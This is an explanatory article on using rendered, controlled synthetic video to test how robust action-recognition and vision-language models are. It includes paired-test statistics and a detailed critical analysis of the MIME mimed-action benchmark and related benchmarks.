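# Controlled synthetic video datasets for testing the robustness of vision models

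## How videos are rendered so that only one factor changes

A computer renders controlled synthetic video from a description of a scene, so an experimenter can set and change each property of the scene separately. Researchers use it to test vision models, mainly action recognition models and vision-language models (VLMs). An action recognition model assigns a clip one label from a fixed list of human actions, such as "playing violin" or "ice skating". A VLM is given images or video and a written question, and answers in text. A model is robust to a property of the video, such as the background, if its answers stay the same when that property changes but the action does not.

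Ordinary test footage cannot show whether a model has this robustness. Basketball clips usually show people in basketball clothes on a basketball court, filmed from the sideline. A model that correctly labels such a clip "playing basketball" may have followed the throw or recognised the court. The court is a confound, a second property that changes along with the one being studied, so their effects cannot be separated.

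Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, put a number on the problem. They took a network trained to recognise places and fitted a simple linear classifier to its output for UCF-101, a standard set of 13,320 filmed clips in 101 action classes. The classifier named the right action 59.7% of the time, against 1% for guessing. (A network trained on places may still pick up a horse or a violin, so not all of the 59.7% belongs to the scenery.)

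Newer models also tend to mistake the action suggested by the background for the one the person is doing. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested models on clips that show a person doing one action against a background taken from a video of another. When the background came from a televised weather forecast, the image-and-text model CLIP labeled 89% of clips "presenting weather forecast" and gave the person's real action in under 4%. Given five possible answers, InternVL3-78B, a large VLM, chose the person's action in 46% of clips and the background's in 48%. Larger versions of InternVL3 chose the person's action more often than smaller ones did, but they chose the background's about as often.

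This kind of cutting and pasting lets an experimenter change the background independently of the action, but not the camera position or the person. Rendering can change all three.

### From a recorded movement to a finished clip

Work usually begins with motion capture. A performer wearing markers moves in front of several cameras, and software reconstructs the movement of the joints in three dimensions. The resulting data records the movement but not the performer's face, the setting or the camera angle. Many dataset makers skip the recording and use *AMASS* (Mahmood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019), which converted 15 motion-capture datasets into one format, for a total of 42 hours of movement by 346 people. For the body, they often use SMPL-X, from *Expressive Body Capture* (Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues, 2019). It represents the body as a surface of 10,475 points over 54 joints, with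 separate sets of numbers for pose, body shape and facial expression.

In principle, an experimenter can therefore keep the pose and replace the body shape, but the same joint angles put the hands in a different place on longer arms and make the feet slide on longer legs. The animator has to retarget the movement, which means transferring it from the performer's skeleton to the character's with corrections. In *BEDLAM2.0*, Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025) use a tool in the Unreal game engine that shifts the pelvis to limit the sliding. Their dataset is for training models that estimate human pose, and they welcome the altered poses as extra variety. In a test, these alterations are a small confound, because replacing a short character with a tall one also changes the movement slightly. Changing only the skin texture avoids this confound because every joint stays in the same place.

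The character then needs clothes and hair, and the scene needs a virtual camera, with a position, a direction and a focal length for every frame. Because the movement is three-dimensional, the experimenter can view the same performance from behind.

Light and background are harder to vary separately. One common method surrounds the character with a panoramic photograph that records brightness in enough detail to light the scene. Tesch and colleagues use such photographs as the only light source in part of their data, so changing the background also changes the lighting. In that part, their cameras mostly rotate in place, because a photograph has no depth for a moving camera to reveal. A fully modelled street or room has depth, but each one also lights the character differently.

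Once the scene is complete, software such as Blender or Unreal Engine renders it into frames. For the MIME benchmark of mimed actions, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, rendered the character alone on a transparent background, then composited the result by placing the frames over photographs. This keeps the lighting on the character the same over every background, though it may not match any of them.

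### The effect of one factor

A rendered video is the output of a function. Write $m$ for the movement, $c$ for the character, $k$ for the camera, $l$ for the light and $b$ for the background; the clip is then $R(m, c, k, l, b)$. Each input is a factor. Let $s$ be the model's score on a clip, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For $N$ recorded movements, the effect of changing the background from $b_0$ to $b_1$ is

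$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,s(R(m_i,c,k,l,b_1)) - s(R(m_i,c,k,l,b_0))\,\big]$$

To measure the effect of the background, researchers render each movement twice, changing only the background, and average the differences in score. If a model gets 80% of answers right with the first background and 70% with the second, switching from the first to the second lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. The background must have caused the difference because nothing else changes within a pair.

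*Procedural Generation of Videos to Train Deep Action Recognition Networks* (de Souza, Gaidon and colleagues, 2017) had already described videos this way to generate training data. It defined a human action video by nine variables, including the human model, the action, the camera, the environment, the weather and the time of day. The team drew values at random to produce PHAV (Procedural Human Action Videos), a set of 39,982 videos of 35 actions, in three days on four gaming graphics cards. Training on PHAV together with filmed clips raised a network's accuracy on HMDB-51, a benchmark of filmed videos covering 51 actions, from 66.6% to 69.5%.

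Synthetic training data such as PHAV needs some changes before it can be used as a controlled test. De Souza and colleagues let the choice of environment depend on the action, so the two can still be correlated in PHAV, much as they are in real footage. They also estimate that just under 10% of the videos contain glitches, such as a character passing through a wall. A network can still learn from training data with these glitches, but in a test that compares paired videos, a glitch in one video adds an unintended difference between the two.

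Researchers had used rendered scenes to test trackers and image features before PHAV, but in action recognition they used rendered video for training before they used it for testing. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) explicitly describe this switch from training to testing. The makers of BEDLAM, the forerunner of BEDLAM2.0, had used its rendering software to train pose models. Băltărețu and colleagues used the same software to test action recognition models already trained on filmed video.

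Băltărețu and colleagues also use the divergence rate instead of the average defined above. The divergence rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes at all, including from one wrong label to another. The average can miss these changes. If a new skin tone turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions changed. The divergence rate shows how sensitive a model is, while $\Delta$ shows whether that sensitivity lowers its accuracy.

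### Changing more than one factor

The formula for $\Delta$ holds the character, camera and light at some fixed setting, and the answer may depend on which. Take an invented model and two factors, with a "misaligned" background meaning one that suggests a different action:

| Accuracy | Plain background | Misaligned background |
|---|---|---|
| Camera in front | 80% | 75% |
| Camera at the side | 75% | 40% |

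An experimenter who varies one factor at a time starts from the top left cell. Changing only the background lowers accuracy by five points, and so does changing only the camera. Both changes look harmless, and adding their effects suggests 70% accuracy when both are made. The actual accuracy is 40%, shown in the bottom right cell, but the experimenter misses this because the design never renders that combination.

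The missing 30 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The misaligned background lowers the score by 5 points from the front but by 35 from the side, and the interaction is the difference between these effects, $(40-75)-(75-80) = -30$. Perhaps the side view hides an arm, so the model has to rely mostly on the scenery. A full-factorial design, which renders every combination, would detect this interaction. It would also give an average background effect of minus 20 points across both cameras, four times the figure from the other design.

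Rendering every combination of factors requires many videos. Ctrl-A-Bias, the dataset of Băltărețu and colleagues, has seven skin tones, two camera positions and three backgrounds, so each movement needs $7 \times 2 \times 3 = 42$ versions. With 20 actions and 10 motion clips for each, that makes 8,400 videos, which took six batches of five to six hours each to generate. Varying one factor at a time would take ten versions of each movement (a base version, six other skin tones, one other camera position and two other backgrounds), or 2,000 videos in total. Adding a factor with four values would quadruple the size of the full set. Băltărețu and colleagues advise anyone who adds factors to test each one independently.

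That is sensible advice about computing time, but following it leaves interactions among the added factors unmeasured. A compromise is to cross only the factors that seem likely to interact. MIME, for example, crosses two characters with three backgrounds and changes the camera angle only in the base version. A one-at-a-time design measures each factor's effect only at the base setting, and the effect may differ at other settings.

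### Why pairs need fewer videos

Pairing also makes a test more sensitive. Suppose again that a model is right on 80 of 100 clips with a plain background and on 70 of 100 with a misaligned one. If the two sets of clips were unrelated, the second might contain harder movements. The usual test for two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

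Now let the same 100 movements appear in both versions, and look at what happened to each:

| | Right on misaligned | Wrong on misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on plain** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong on plain** | 2 | 18 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, ignores the 86 movements whose outcome stayed the same because they give no information about the direction of the change. If the background made no difference, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then have a probability of about 0.013, so the same accuracies now provide much stronger evidence than before.

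Pairing helps only when the model's results on the two versions mostly agree. If the model had gone from right to wrong on 25 movements and from wrong to right on 15, the accuracies would still be 80% and 70%, but the p-value would be about 0.15 and pairing would not have helped.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for planning such a test. The number of pairs needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ is

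$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. The squared bracket is about 7.85 for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, Kotawala calculates that a paired design needs 1,028 pairs, while two separate samples would need 1,471 items each. For video, that means 2,056 clips instead of 2,942, and only 1,028 recorded movements instead of 2,942, because each movement is used in two clips. With a correlation of 0.8, the same formula would give only 294 pairs. Kotawala's data are language models' answers to shared questions, and across 40 comparisons the paired design reduced the number of items needed by a median factor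 of 2.15.

These numbers are still large compared with the size of many video tests. For the invented model above, with 100 pairs of which 14 change, the test could detect an effect with 80% power only if it were about ten points or larger. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a similar example for text classifiers, in which a McNemar test had a power of roughly 0.25 with 500 items and close to 0.80 with 2,000.

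A small test can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video a VLM sees, with the model, questions and grading fixed. The differences were slight on the full set of 900 questions, and 35.8% of random 200-question subsets drawn from the same results reversed the sign of the effect. The audit also found that in some runs labelled as including a speech transcript, the software had inserted no text, so the comparison did not measure the effect of adding a transcript. No significance test would catch this fault. The equivalent precaution with rendered video is to look at the clips and check that the intended change is there.

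### Factors that should not matter and factors that carry evidence

When changing one factor reliably changes a model's label, the factor's relevance to the action helps determine whether the model is at fault. A person's skin colour is irrelevant to whether they are turning a cartwheel, so a model whose label changes with it has been wrong at least once. But a swimming pool is some evidence that the person in it is swimming, so a model whose label changes with the pool is not necessarily at fault.

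Zhou and colleagues gave a classifier only the cut-out person, without any background. Removing the background raised its accuracy on clips with swapped backgrounds from 9.6% to 23.3%, but lowered it on ordinary clips from 49.9% to 23.5%. The background is usually sound evidence of the action, and misaligned clips are constructed so that it misleads. The drop in accuracy on misaligned clips measures how heavily the model weighs the scene against the movement. Deciding whether it weighs the scene too heavily requires an outside standard. One possible standard is human performance. If people can easily name the action in a misaligned clip, the movement alone was enough to identify it.

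Moving the camera doesn't change the action, but it can hide part of it. A person's body can block the view of their hands, and a close camera can cut off their legs. Part of a drop in accuracy may therefore be due to missing visual information rather than a weakness in the model.

The distinction between the two kinds of factor is also not purely statistical. Skin tone might well correlate with some action in a given collection of film, and a model could raise its score by exploiting that correlation. The experimenter rejects skin tone as evidence based on a judgement about fair treatment, and has to make that judgement before interpreting the results.

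### The domain gap

The standing objection to testing models on rendered video is that rendered people do not look like filmed ones. This is a domain gap, a difference between two kinds of video that can by itself change a model's performance. Sometimes the difference is easy to identify. For example, the bodies in the original BEDLAM had bare feet, and Tesch and colleagues added shoes to the new version because people in real footage usually wear them. More often, the gap combines differences in skin, cloth, light and the way a body meets the ground. A model trained almost entirely on real footage may do badly on rendered clips for reasons unrelated to the factor being tested.

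Pairing answers part of the objection. Both clips in a pair are rendered, so if rendering lowers accuracy by the same amount in each, the loss cancels in the subtraction. Two problems remain. First, a model that is close to guessing on rendered video has little accuracy left to lose, so its measured effects will be small even if they would be large on film. Băltărețu and colleagues dropped two of their five models because they performed near chance. Second, whether a clip is rendered or filmed might interact with the factor being tested, as in the table of invented accuracies. For example, a model might rely on the background more when the body looks unfamiliar than it would with a real person. The measured effect would then be correct for rendered clips but too large for film, and testing more rendered pairs would not reveal the discrepancy.

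Some evidence suggests that the gap has more to do with surroundings than with movement. In *How Transferable are Video Representations Based on Synthetic Data?*, Kim, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained networks on either 150,000 rendered clips, including some from PHAV, or the same number of filmed clips, then trained all of them further on several filmed benchmarks. On UCF-101, where the scenery reveals a lot about the action, the network that started on filmed clips scored higher, 86.2% to 83.4%. On Diving48, where the competition dives all have similar backdrops, the network that started on rendered clips was level or slightly better, 63.5% to 62.8%. Kim and colleagues conclude that rendered clips mainly lack the objects and places that help identify an action, and that movement transfers well.

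The further training may make the rendered clips look more useful than they are, though. When Kim and colleagues froze the networks and fitted only a final linear layer, the gap on UCF-101 widened to 69.9% versus 28.0%. They also trained on rendered clips and tested on filmed ones, whereas a robustness test does the reverse. A direct check would need the same pairs on film, but actors do not repeat a movement exactly. Generative models can now produce or edit realistic footage, but they may change more than the intended factor.

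## The MIME benchmark: mimed actions with changed backgrounds, characters and camera angles

People can recognise a mimed basketball shot from the movement alone, without a ball, hoop or court. This makes mime a good starting point for a controlled test, because an experimenter can add scenery to the movement and see how much a model's answers change. Cho and colleagues built the benchmark MIME (Mime Identification Multimodal Evaluation) on this idea and tested six VLMs on it.

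Mime also avoids the need to edit objects out of videos. In most real actions the object is part of the movement, so removing it leaves a gap or a pair of hands closed around nothing. But mimed movements differ slightly from real ones. A person miming a deadlift doesn't strain against a weight, so a model that recognises real deadlifts might fail on the mimed version. Here Cho and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which people agreed closely about what mimed actions meant, more closely than they did about gestures in general.

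### How the team made 860 videos

The team started from 75 candidate actions that normally involve an object or a setting, such as playing the violin or swimming. This excluded actions like waving. Two actors, a male amateur and a female professional, performed the candidates on a Vicon motion-capture stage. They wore the standard 53 body markers plus 10 finger markers, because holding an imaginary cup can look much like holding an imaginary phone. Each actor did three takes and varied them where possible, for example by changing the swimming stroke. For difficult actions such as the shot put, they copied professional athletes on YouTube.

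Three authors then tried to name the action in each rendered clip without seeing its intended label. A clip stayed in the set only if at least two of them gave it the same name. This left 86 clips covering 47 of the 75 candidate actions. The rule excludes movements that nobody could identify, but it also partly explains why human scores on MIME are high.

A Blender script then aligned the resting poses of performer and character, retargeted the movement to a free character from the Mixamo library, and added a sun lamp, a floor to catch the shadow and a camera far enough back to keep the whole action in view. The background photographs come from Wikimedia Commons. The team looked for ones with open space in the middle, but the character still looks too large in a few.

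Every movement appears in ten variants, which gives 860 videos:

| Character | Background | Camera position | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in casual clothes | Blank | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 |
| Man in casual clothes | Aligned, misaligned | 0° | 2 |
| Woman in casual clothes | Blank | 0° | 1 |
| Figure in a science-fiction spacesuit | Blank, aligned, misaligned | 0° | 3 |

The spacesuit is meant to mislead models. Cho and colleagues considered stranger characters, but very different body proportions made the limbs overlap, and some actions became unrecognisable.

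### Two ways of asking the question

In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of four actions, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The three wrong answers are chosen at random from the other MIME labels, excluding the ten closest in meaning to the right answer. This exclusion prevents questions with two defensible answers, but it also makes the test easier. The options in one sample question are playing the harp, using a phone, shooting a basketball and playing the guitar.

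In the free-form format, the tested model answers with a phrase of under five words. A small language model converts this phrase and the correct label into vectors, and the answer counts as right if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). Some answers are scored wrongly with this threshold. For example, "baseball swing" is accepted for a baseball pitch, and "pulling" is rejected for dragging.

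Both prompts describe the person as miming. The free-form prompt also includes a note that relevant objects or backgrounds may be absent and an instruction to think only about the action. Any influence of the photograph on a free-form answer therefore occurs despite that instruction.

For comparison, 60 people from the University of Southern California's engineering school each named the actions in 43 clips, first in their own words and then by choosing from the four options. Three people saw each clip. In their own words, they named about 88% of actions correctly on the first clips and 93% on the rest, a small difference that may come from having seen the options for earlier clips.

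### Backgrounds and the spacesuit

These are the percentages of right answers in multiple choice, where "Suit" stands for the spacesuit character:

| Model | Blank | Aligned | Misaligned | Suit, blank | Suit, aligned | Suit, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 34.9 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 60.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 39.5 | 68.6 | 32.6 | 34.9 | 64.0 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 29.1 | 73.3 | 31.4 | 44.2 | 72.1 | 36.1 |
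| InternVL2.5 8B | 31.4 | 57.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 59.3 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 67.4 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 75.6 | 36.1 |
| People | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

The free-form scores on the same clips were much lower for the models:

| Model | Blank | Aligned | Misaligned | Suit, blank | Suit, aligned | Suit, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
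| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.3 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 5.8 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 2.3 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 20.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 33.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 46.5 | 3.5 |
| People | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 95.0 |

On a blank background, several models scored barely above chance, and none could name more than a fifth of the actions unaided. The same models did about as well as people on control clips of the real actions, filmed with their usual props and settings.

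Some results in Cho and colleagues' table contradict their claim in the introduction that all models stay below 10% on the adversarial variants (the spacesuit and the misaligned backgrounds). In multiple choice, scores on the misaligned backgrounds alone range from 22.1% to 37.2%. Even in the free-form format, Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 12.8% with the ordinary character on a misaligned background, and all six models score above 20% with the spacesuit on an aligned one.

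With the ordinary character in multiple choice, an aligned background photograph raises the six models' average score by 28 percentage points, while a misaligned one lowers it by only 7. Phi-3.5 does slightly better with a misaligned background than with none. Cho and colleagues remark that misaligned backgrounds hurt the open-weight models less than the closed ones, but this difference comes from Gemini, which dropped 15 points. GPT-4o Mini, the other closed model, dropped 4.7 points, a smaller loss than that of three of the four open-weight models.

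Part of this asymmetry comes from the test itself. A model at 31% can fall only six points before it reaches chance. The answer options also weaken the effect of a misaligned background, because they usually don't include the action it suggests. For example, if the photograph suggests bowling, which is one of MIME's 47 types, the three wrong answers are drawn from the 36 or so labels left after the filter, so bowling has roughly a one in twelve chance of being among them. An aligned background always suggests one of the four options, and the filter has removed the closest alternatives to that option.

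### Gemini 1.5 Flash, step by step

Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score on the blank background, so it had the most room to fall. In numbers of clips, its multiple-choice results were:

| | Blank | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Casual clothes** | 45 of 86 (52.3%) | 59 of 86 (68.6%) | 32 of 86 (37.2%) |
| **Spacesuit** | 38 of 86 (44.2%) | 65 of 86 (75.6%) | 31 of 86 (36.1%) |

With casual clothes, an aligned background adds $68.6-52.3=16.3$ points and a misaligned one takes away 15.1. With the spacesuit the same changes add 31.4 and take away 8.1. The interaction between the character and the aligned background is therefore

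$$(75.6-44.2)-(68.6-52.3)=31.4-16.3=15.1 \text{ points.}$$

For the misaligned background, the corresponding figure is $-8.1-(-15.1)=7.0$ points. The spacesuit seems to double the benefit of an aligned background and halve the harm from a misaligned one.

The results don't fit well with the idea that a bulky suit hides the movement and makes the model rely on the background photograph. If that were the reason, a misleading photograph should do more harm with the suit than without it, but it does less. This may be partly because accuracy of 36% is not far above guessing and has little room to fall. The explanation also doesn't fit the other models. For Phi-3.5, the interaction with the aligned background is 16.3 points in the opposite direction, and the average over all six models is about 3 points.

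An interaction of this size could be due to chance. A score near 50% on 86 clips has a standard error of about 5.4 points. The interaction combines four such scores, so its standard error would be about 10 points if they were unrelated. Pairing reduces that, but the 15.1-point interaction would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the correlation between outcomes exceeded 0.4.

The simple effects are easier to judge. Cho and colleagues publish only totals, while McNemar's test requires the number of clips that changed in each direction, but the totals limit what those numbers can be. When the spacesuit character moves from a blank to an aligned background, the number of right answers rises by 27. At worst, 48 clips changed from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong. Even that split has a p-value of about 0.002, so the gain is statistically significant. The same worst-case calculation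 also gives a p-value below 0.05 for the other five models with casual clothes.

The smaller effects on Gemini with casual clothes are less certain. If its outcomes on the two versions were unrelated, the 14-clip gain from an aligned background would have a p-value of about 0.04, and the 13-clip loss from a misaligned one about 0.07. Both p-values would be lower if the outcomes were correlated, which is likely because the two versions show the same movement. On a blank background, Gemini got seven fewer clips right with the spacesuit, a difference that would pass the significance threshold only if at most one clip had gone from wrong to right.

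These calculations also wrongly treat the 86 clips as independent. The clips that the team used for fine-tuning include five of swimming and three of arm curls. If a model got either all or none of the clips of each action right, the set would be equivalent to at most 47 independent clips, and the standard error of a score near 50% would be at least 7 points.

MIME's firmest result is that, with the ordinary character, every model's multiple-choice score rises by 29 to 42 points when an aligned background photograph replaces a misaligned one. This is also the cleanest comparison, because both versions put a rendered body on a photograph. Replacing a blank background with an aligned one adds both a photograph and a clue to the action, and MIME has no neutral photograph that would separate the two effects.

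### Camera angle and gender

The other variants all use a blank background. These are the multiple-choice scores:

| Model | Man, 0° | Man, 90° | Man, 180° | Man, 270° | Woman, 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 34.9 | 34.9 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
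| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 47.7 |
| People | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

The models' scores vary more across the four camera angles than people's do, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 for people. Cho and colleagues take this as another sign of poor robustness, but the numbers don't support that conclusion. A score near 99% has almost no room to vary, whereas sampling error alone could move a score near 40% by several points from one set of 86 clips to another. In the free-form format, people's scores vary more than any model's, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, because most of the models now score near a limit of the scale.

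The six models' average accuracy is lowest for the front view, at 38%, and is about 41% from behind. A person's hands are usually hidden from behind, so a model that relied on them should have lost accuracy. Perhaps these models made little use of the hands. The divergence rate that Băltărețu and colleagues use would be a better measure of sensitivity to angle.

Replacing the man with the woman changes each model's multiple-choice score by two to five clips, raising four models' scores and lowering two. In the free-form format, no model's score changes by more than three clips. Cho and colleagues reasonably report no consistent preference for either character, but a test of this size could easily miss a consistent preference of five points. The comparison also uses only one male and one female figure, who differ in clothes and build.

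### Trying to raise the scores

Cho and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), in which the model describes the movement before it answers. On multiple-choice questions with blank backgrounds, this raised Phi-3.5's accuracy from 29.1% to 41.9% and Qwen2.5-VL 3B's from 34.9% to 43.0%, but lowered InternVL2.5's from 31.4% to 25.6%. On misaligned backgrounds, Phi-3.5 lost seven points and InternVL2.5 gained ten. The free-form comparison is even weaker evidence of the method's effect, because the ordinary free-form prompt already lets the model reason before it answers.

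Worked examples did more. For the two closed models, Cho and colleagues put three solved clips in the prompt (a football shot, fishing and playing the violin), a method known as few-shot prompting. GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice scores rose sharply:

| GPT-4o Mini | Blank | Aligned | Misaligned | Suit, blank | Suit, aligned | Suit, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 41.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 67.4 | 36.1 |
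| Three examples | 74.4 | 94.2 | 52.3 | 70.9 | 89.5 | 59.3 |

So the often-quoted best score of 52.3% on MIME is the best without examples. GPT-4o Mini got to 74.4% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rose only from 52.3% to 57.0%. (The paper says that the few-shot tests used fewer clips, yet the percentages fit whole numbers out of 86. If the three example clips did count towards the score, they could account for at most 3.5 points.)

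These results also give the clearest evidence that misaligned backgrounds reduce accuracy. Without examples, GPT-4o Mini was not far above guessing, so a misaligned background lowered its accuracy by less than five percentage points. With examples, its accuracy started much higher, and the same background photographs lowered it by 22 points. That drop of 19 clips has a p-value of about 0.02 even in the worst case. The weak effect in the first table was therefore largely a floor effect, and a more capable model might well show a larger drop than a poor one.

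It is less clear how the examples helped GPT-4o Mini. Fishing has little to do with climbing or arm curls, and the model's free-form score on blank backgrounds did not improve (11.6% before, 9.3% after). The examples seem to have helped it choose between four options but not name an action. However, the few-shot free-form prompt also omits the explanation that objects and backgrounds may be missing, and this omission may have cancelled a gain from the examples.

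Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, did not improve scores. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned three models, using 36 clips for training, 14 for validation and 36 for testing, and adjusted only the part of each model that processes images. Multiple-choice scores on the blank background fell by about three points for all three, and free-form scores fell to zero. The team attributes this to overfitting on too little data and leaves open whether a larger training set would work.

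### What the wrong answers looked like

To find out where the models went wrong, Cho and colleagues read the descriptions that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote before its free-form answers. On a blank background, 54% of all its predictions followed a partly correct description of the movement and 16% followed a completely wrong one. It described arm curls as a wind-up and throw, and drinking from a cup as holding a phone to the ear. In another 13% of cases, it described the movement correctly but named the wrong action, such as bowling for a baseball pitch. A further 3.5% of its answers differed from the intended action but still fitted the movement, such as "falling down" for a person doing backstroke on dry land.

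These shares agree with the paper's summary that about 80% of failures came from faulty observation and 15% from faulty interpretation. They agree less well with its scores. The categories cover 86% of predictions, leaving 14% correct, but the results table gives the same model 22.1% with this prompt. The people who sorted the answers may have been stricter than the similarity threshold.

Backgrounds could help or hurt accuracy. When the background photograph matched the action, 43% of the answers that had been wrong became right. Cho and colleagues attributed 24% of all predictions with mismatched backgrounds to confusion by the scenery. For example, a model shown a clip of mimed climbing in front of a concert hall answered "conducting orchestra" and described sweeping, expressive arm movements.

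In that last example, the arms moved exactly as they had on the blank background, so the photograph must have affected the model's description as well as its conclusion. A written description may be a justification for an answer the model was already going to give, and is not a neutral record of what the model extracted from the video. If it is such a justification, some of the "faulty observations" are really faulty guesses.

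### Does an aligned background test robustness?

Strictly speaking, a gain of 28 points from an aligned photograph is a failure of robustness, but the photograph is also evidence for the correct answer. With four unrelated options, the photograph alone may be enough to identify that answer. An aligned background therefore partly tests whether the model can match a place to a phrase. Showing the photograph without the person would be an easy way to measure how much of the score this explains, but none of MIME's ten variants does so.

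People's scores don't settle the matter either. They hardly change between a blank and an aligned background, but at 99.6% they have almost no room to rise, so people may still use scenery. Their 99.2% on misaligned backgrounds is more informative, since it shows that they could recognize the actions from the movement even when the background was misleading.

A different design removes the ambiguity by keeping the scenery and taking away the action. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected YouTube clips in which a person stands near a piano without playing it, or players dribble and pass on a basketball court but never dunk. Models chose from eleven answers, including the absent action and "None". Four of the models that they tested are also in MIME:

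| Model | Right when the action happens | Right when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 92.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.4% | 25.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 93.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 90.1% | 21.5% |

The best model in the study, VideoLLaMA3 7B, reached 51.5% on clips without the action. Some of the gap may come from a general tendency to avoid answering "None". The clips with and without the action are also different videos, so they aren't controlled pairs like MIME's variants. Still, these models often report a dunk that never took place, which makes it less plausible that they use the court only to support what they infer from the movement, as a charitable reading of MIME's aligned scores would suggest.

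### The missing photorealism

Cho and colleagues name MIME's lack of photorealism, and the resulting domain gap, as its main limitation. They argue that people understand the clips easily, so a model with a robust grasp of human gesture should too. They also think a model that succeeds across all the characters, backgrounds and camera angles is unlikely to do badly on real footage. Better graphics should narrow the gap over time. They rendered the clips because they could not replace backgrounds consistently in real footage, and because the video generators they tried kept adding the missing props or got the action wrong.

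The human scores prove that the clips contain enough information, but a model may still fail because rendered bodies are unfamiliar to it rather than because it lacks understanding. The reply also doesn't address the imbalance between MIME's animated bodies and its backgrounds, which are real photographs. If rendering makes the movement harder to read but not the scenery, a model could rely on the scenery more than it would with filmed mime. Pairing can't remove that bias, because every clip with a photograph has it.

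Models also do poorly on footage of real mimes, which suggests that rendering does not fully explain their low scores on MIME. *MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) contains 806 questions about 101 mime performances on YouTube. On questions about which object or activity the mime was imagining, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 20.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.4%, against 89.8% for people. The four open-weight models scored between 6.6% and 9.5%, roughly what they scored without the video. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve results here either. The performances last between one and ten minutes and tell a story, so the scores are not directly comparable with MIME's.

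### Newer models

Published results on MIME seem to end with these six models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. *Watch and Learn* (2026) gives scores for a newer model with "MIME", but that is an unrelated training dataset with the same name. Results for later models have to come from other tests of human movement.

The benchmark closest to MIME is *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which renders 992 motion-capture clips from AMASS with a plain, gender-neutral body and a fixed camera in front. Like MIME's blank-background videos, the clips have no scenery to help models recognize the action, but they show ordinary actions such as walking and kicking. In the 1,307 tasks, models choose all the correct answers from four options, describe a clip, or find and correct a mistake in a description.

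Of the twelve models tested, Qwen3.6-Plus chose exactly the right options 60% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash 59%. As on MIME, describing the movement freely was harder. No model scored above 44 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Flash found 77% of the mistakes in the descriptions but corrected only 45%. The most common weakness was direction. On a scale that measures the overlap between the chosen and correct answers, the closed models averaged 74 on questions about which body parts were moving and 51 on questions about which way the person was going. Cao and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Flash judge computer-generated movements. Its preferences agreed well with people's for single actions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement) but hardly at all for movements with separate instructions for each body part (0.10).

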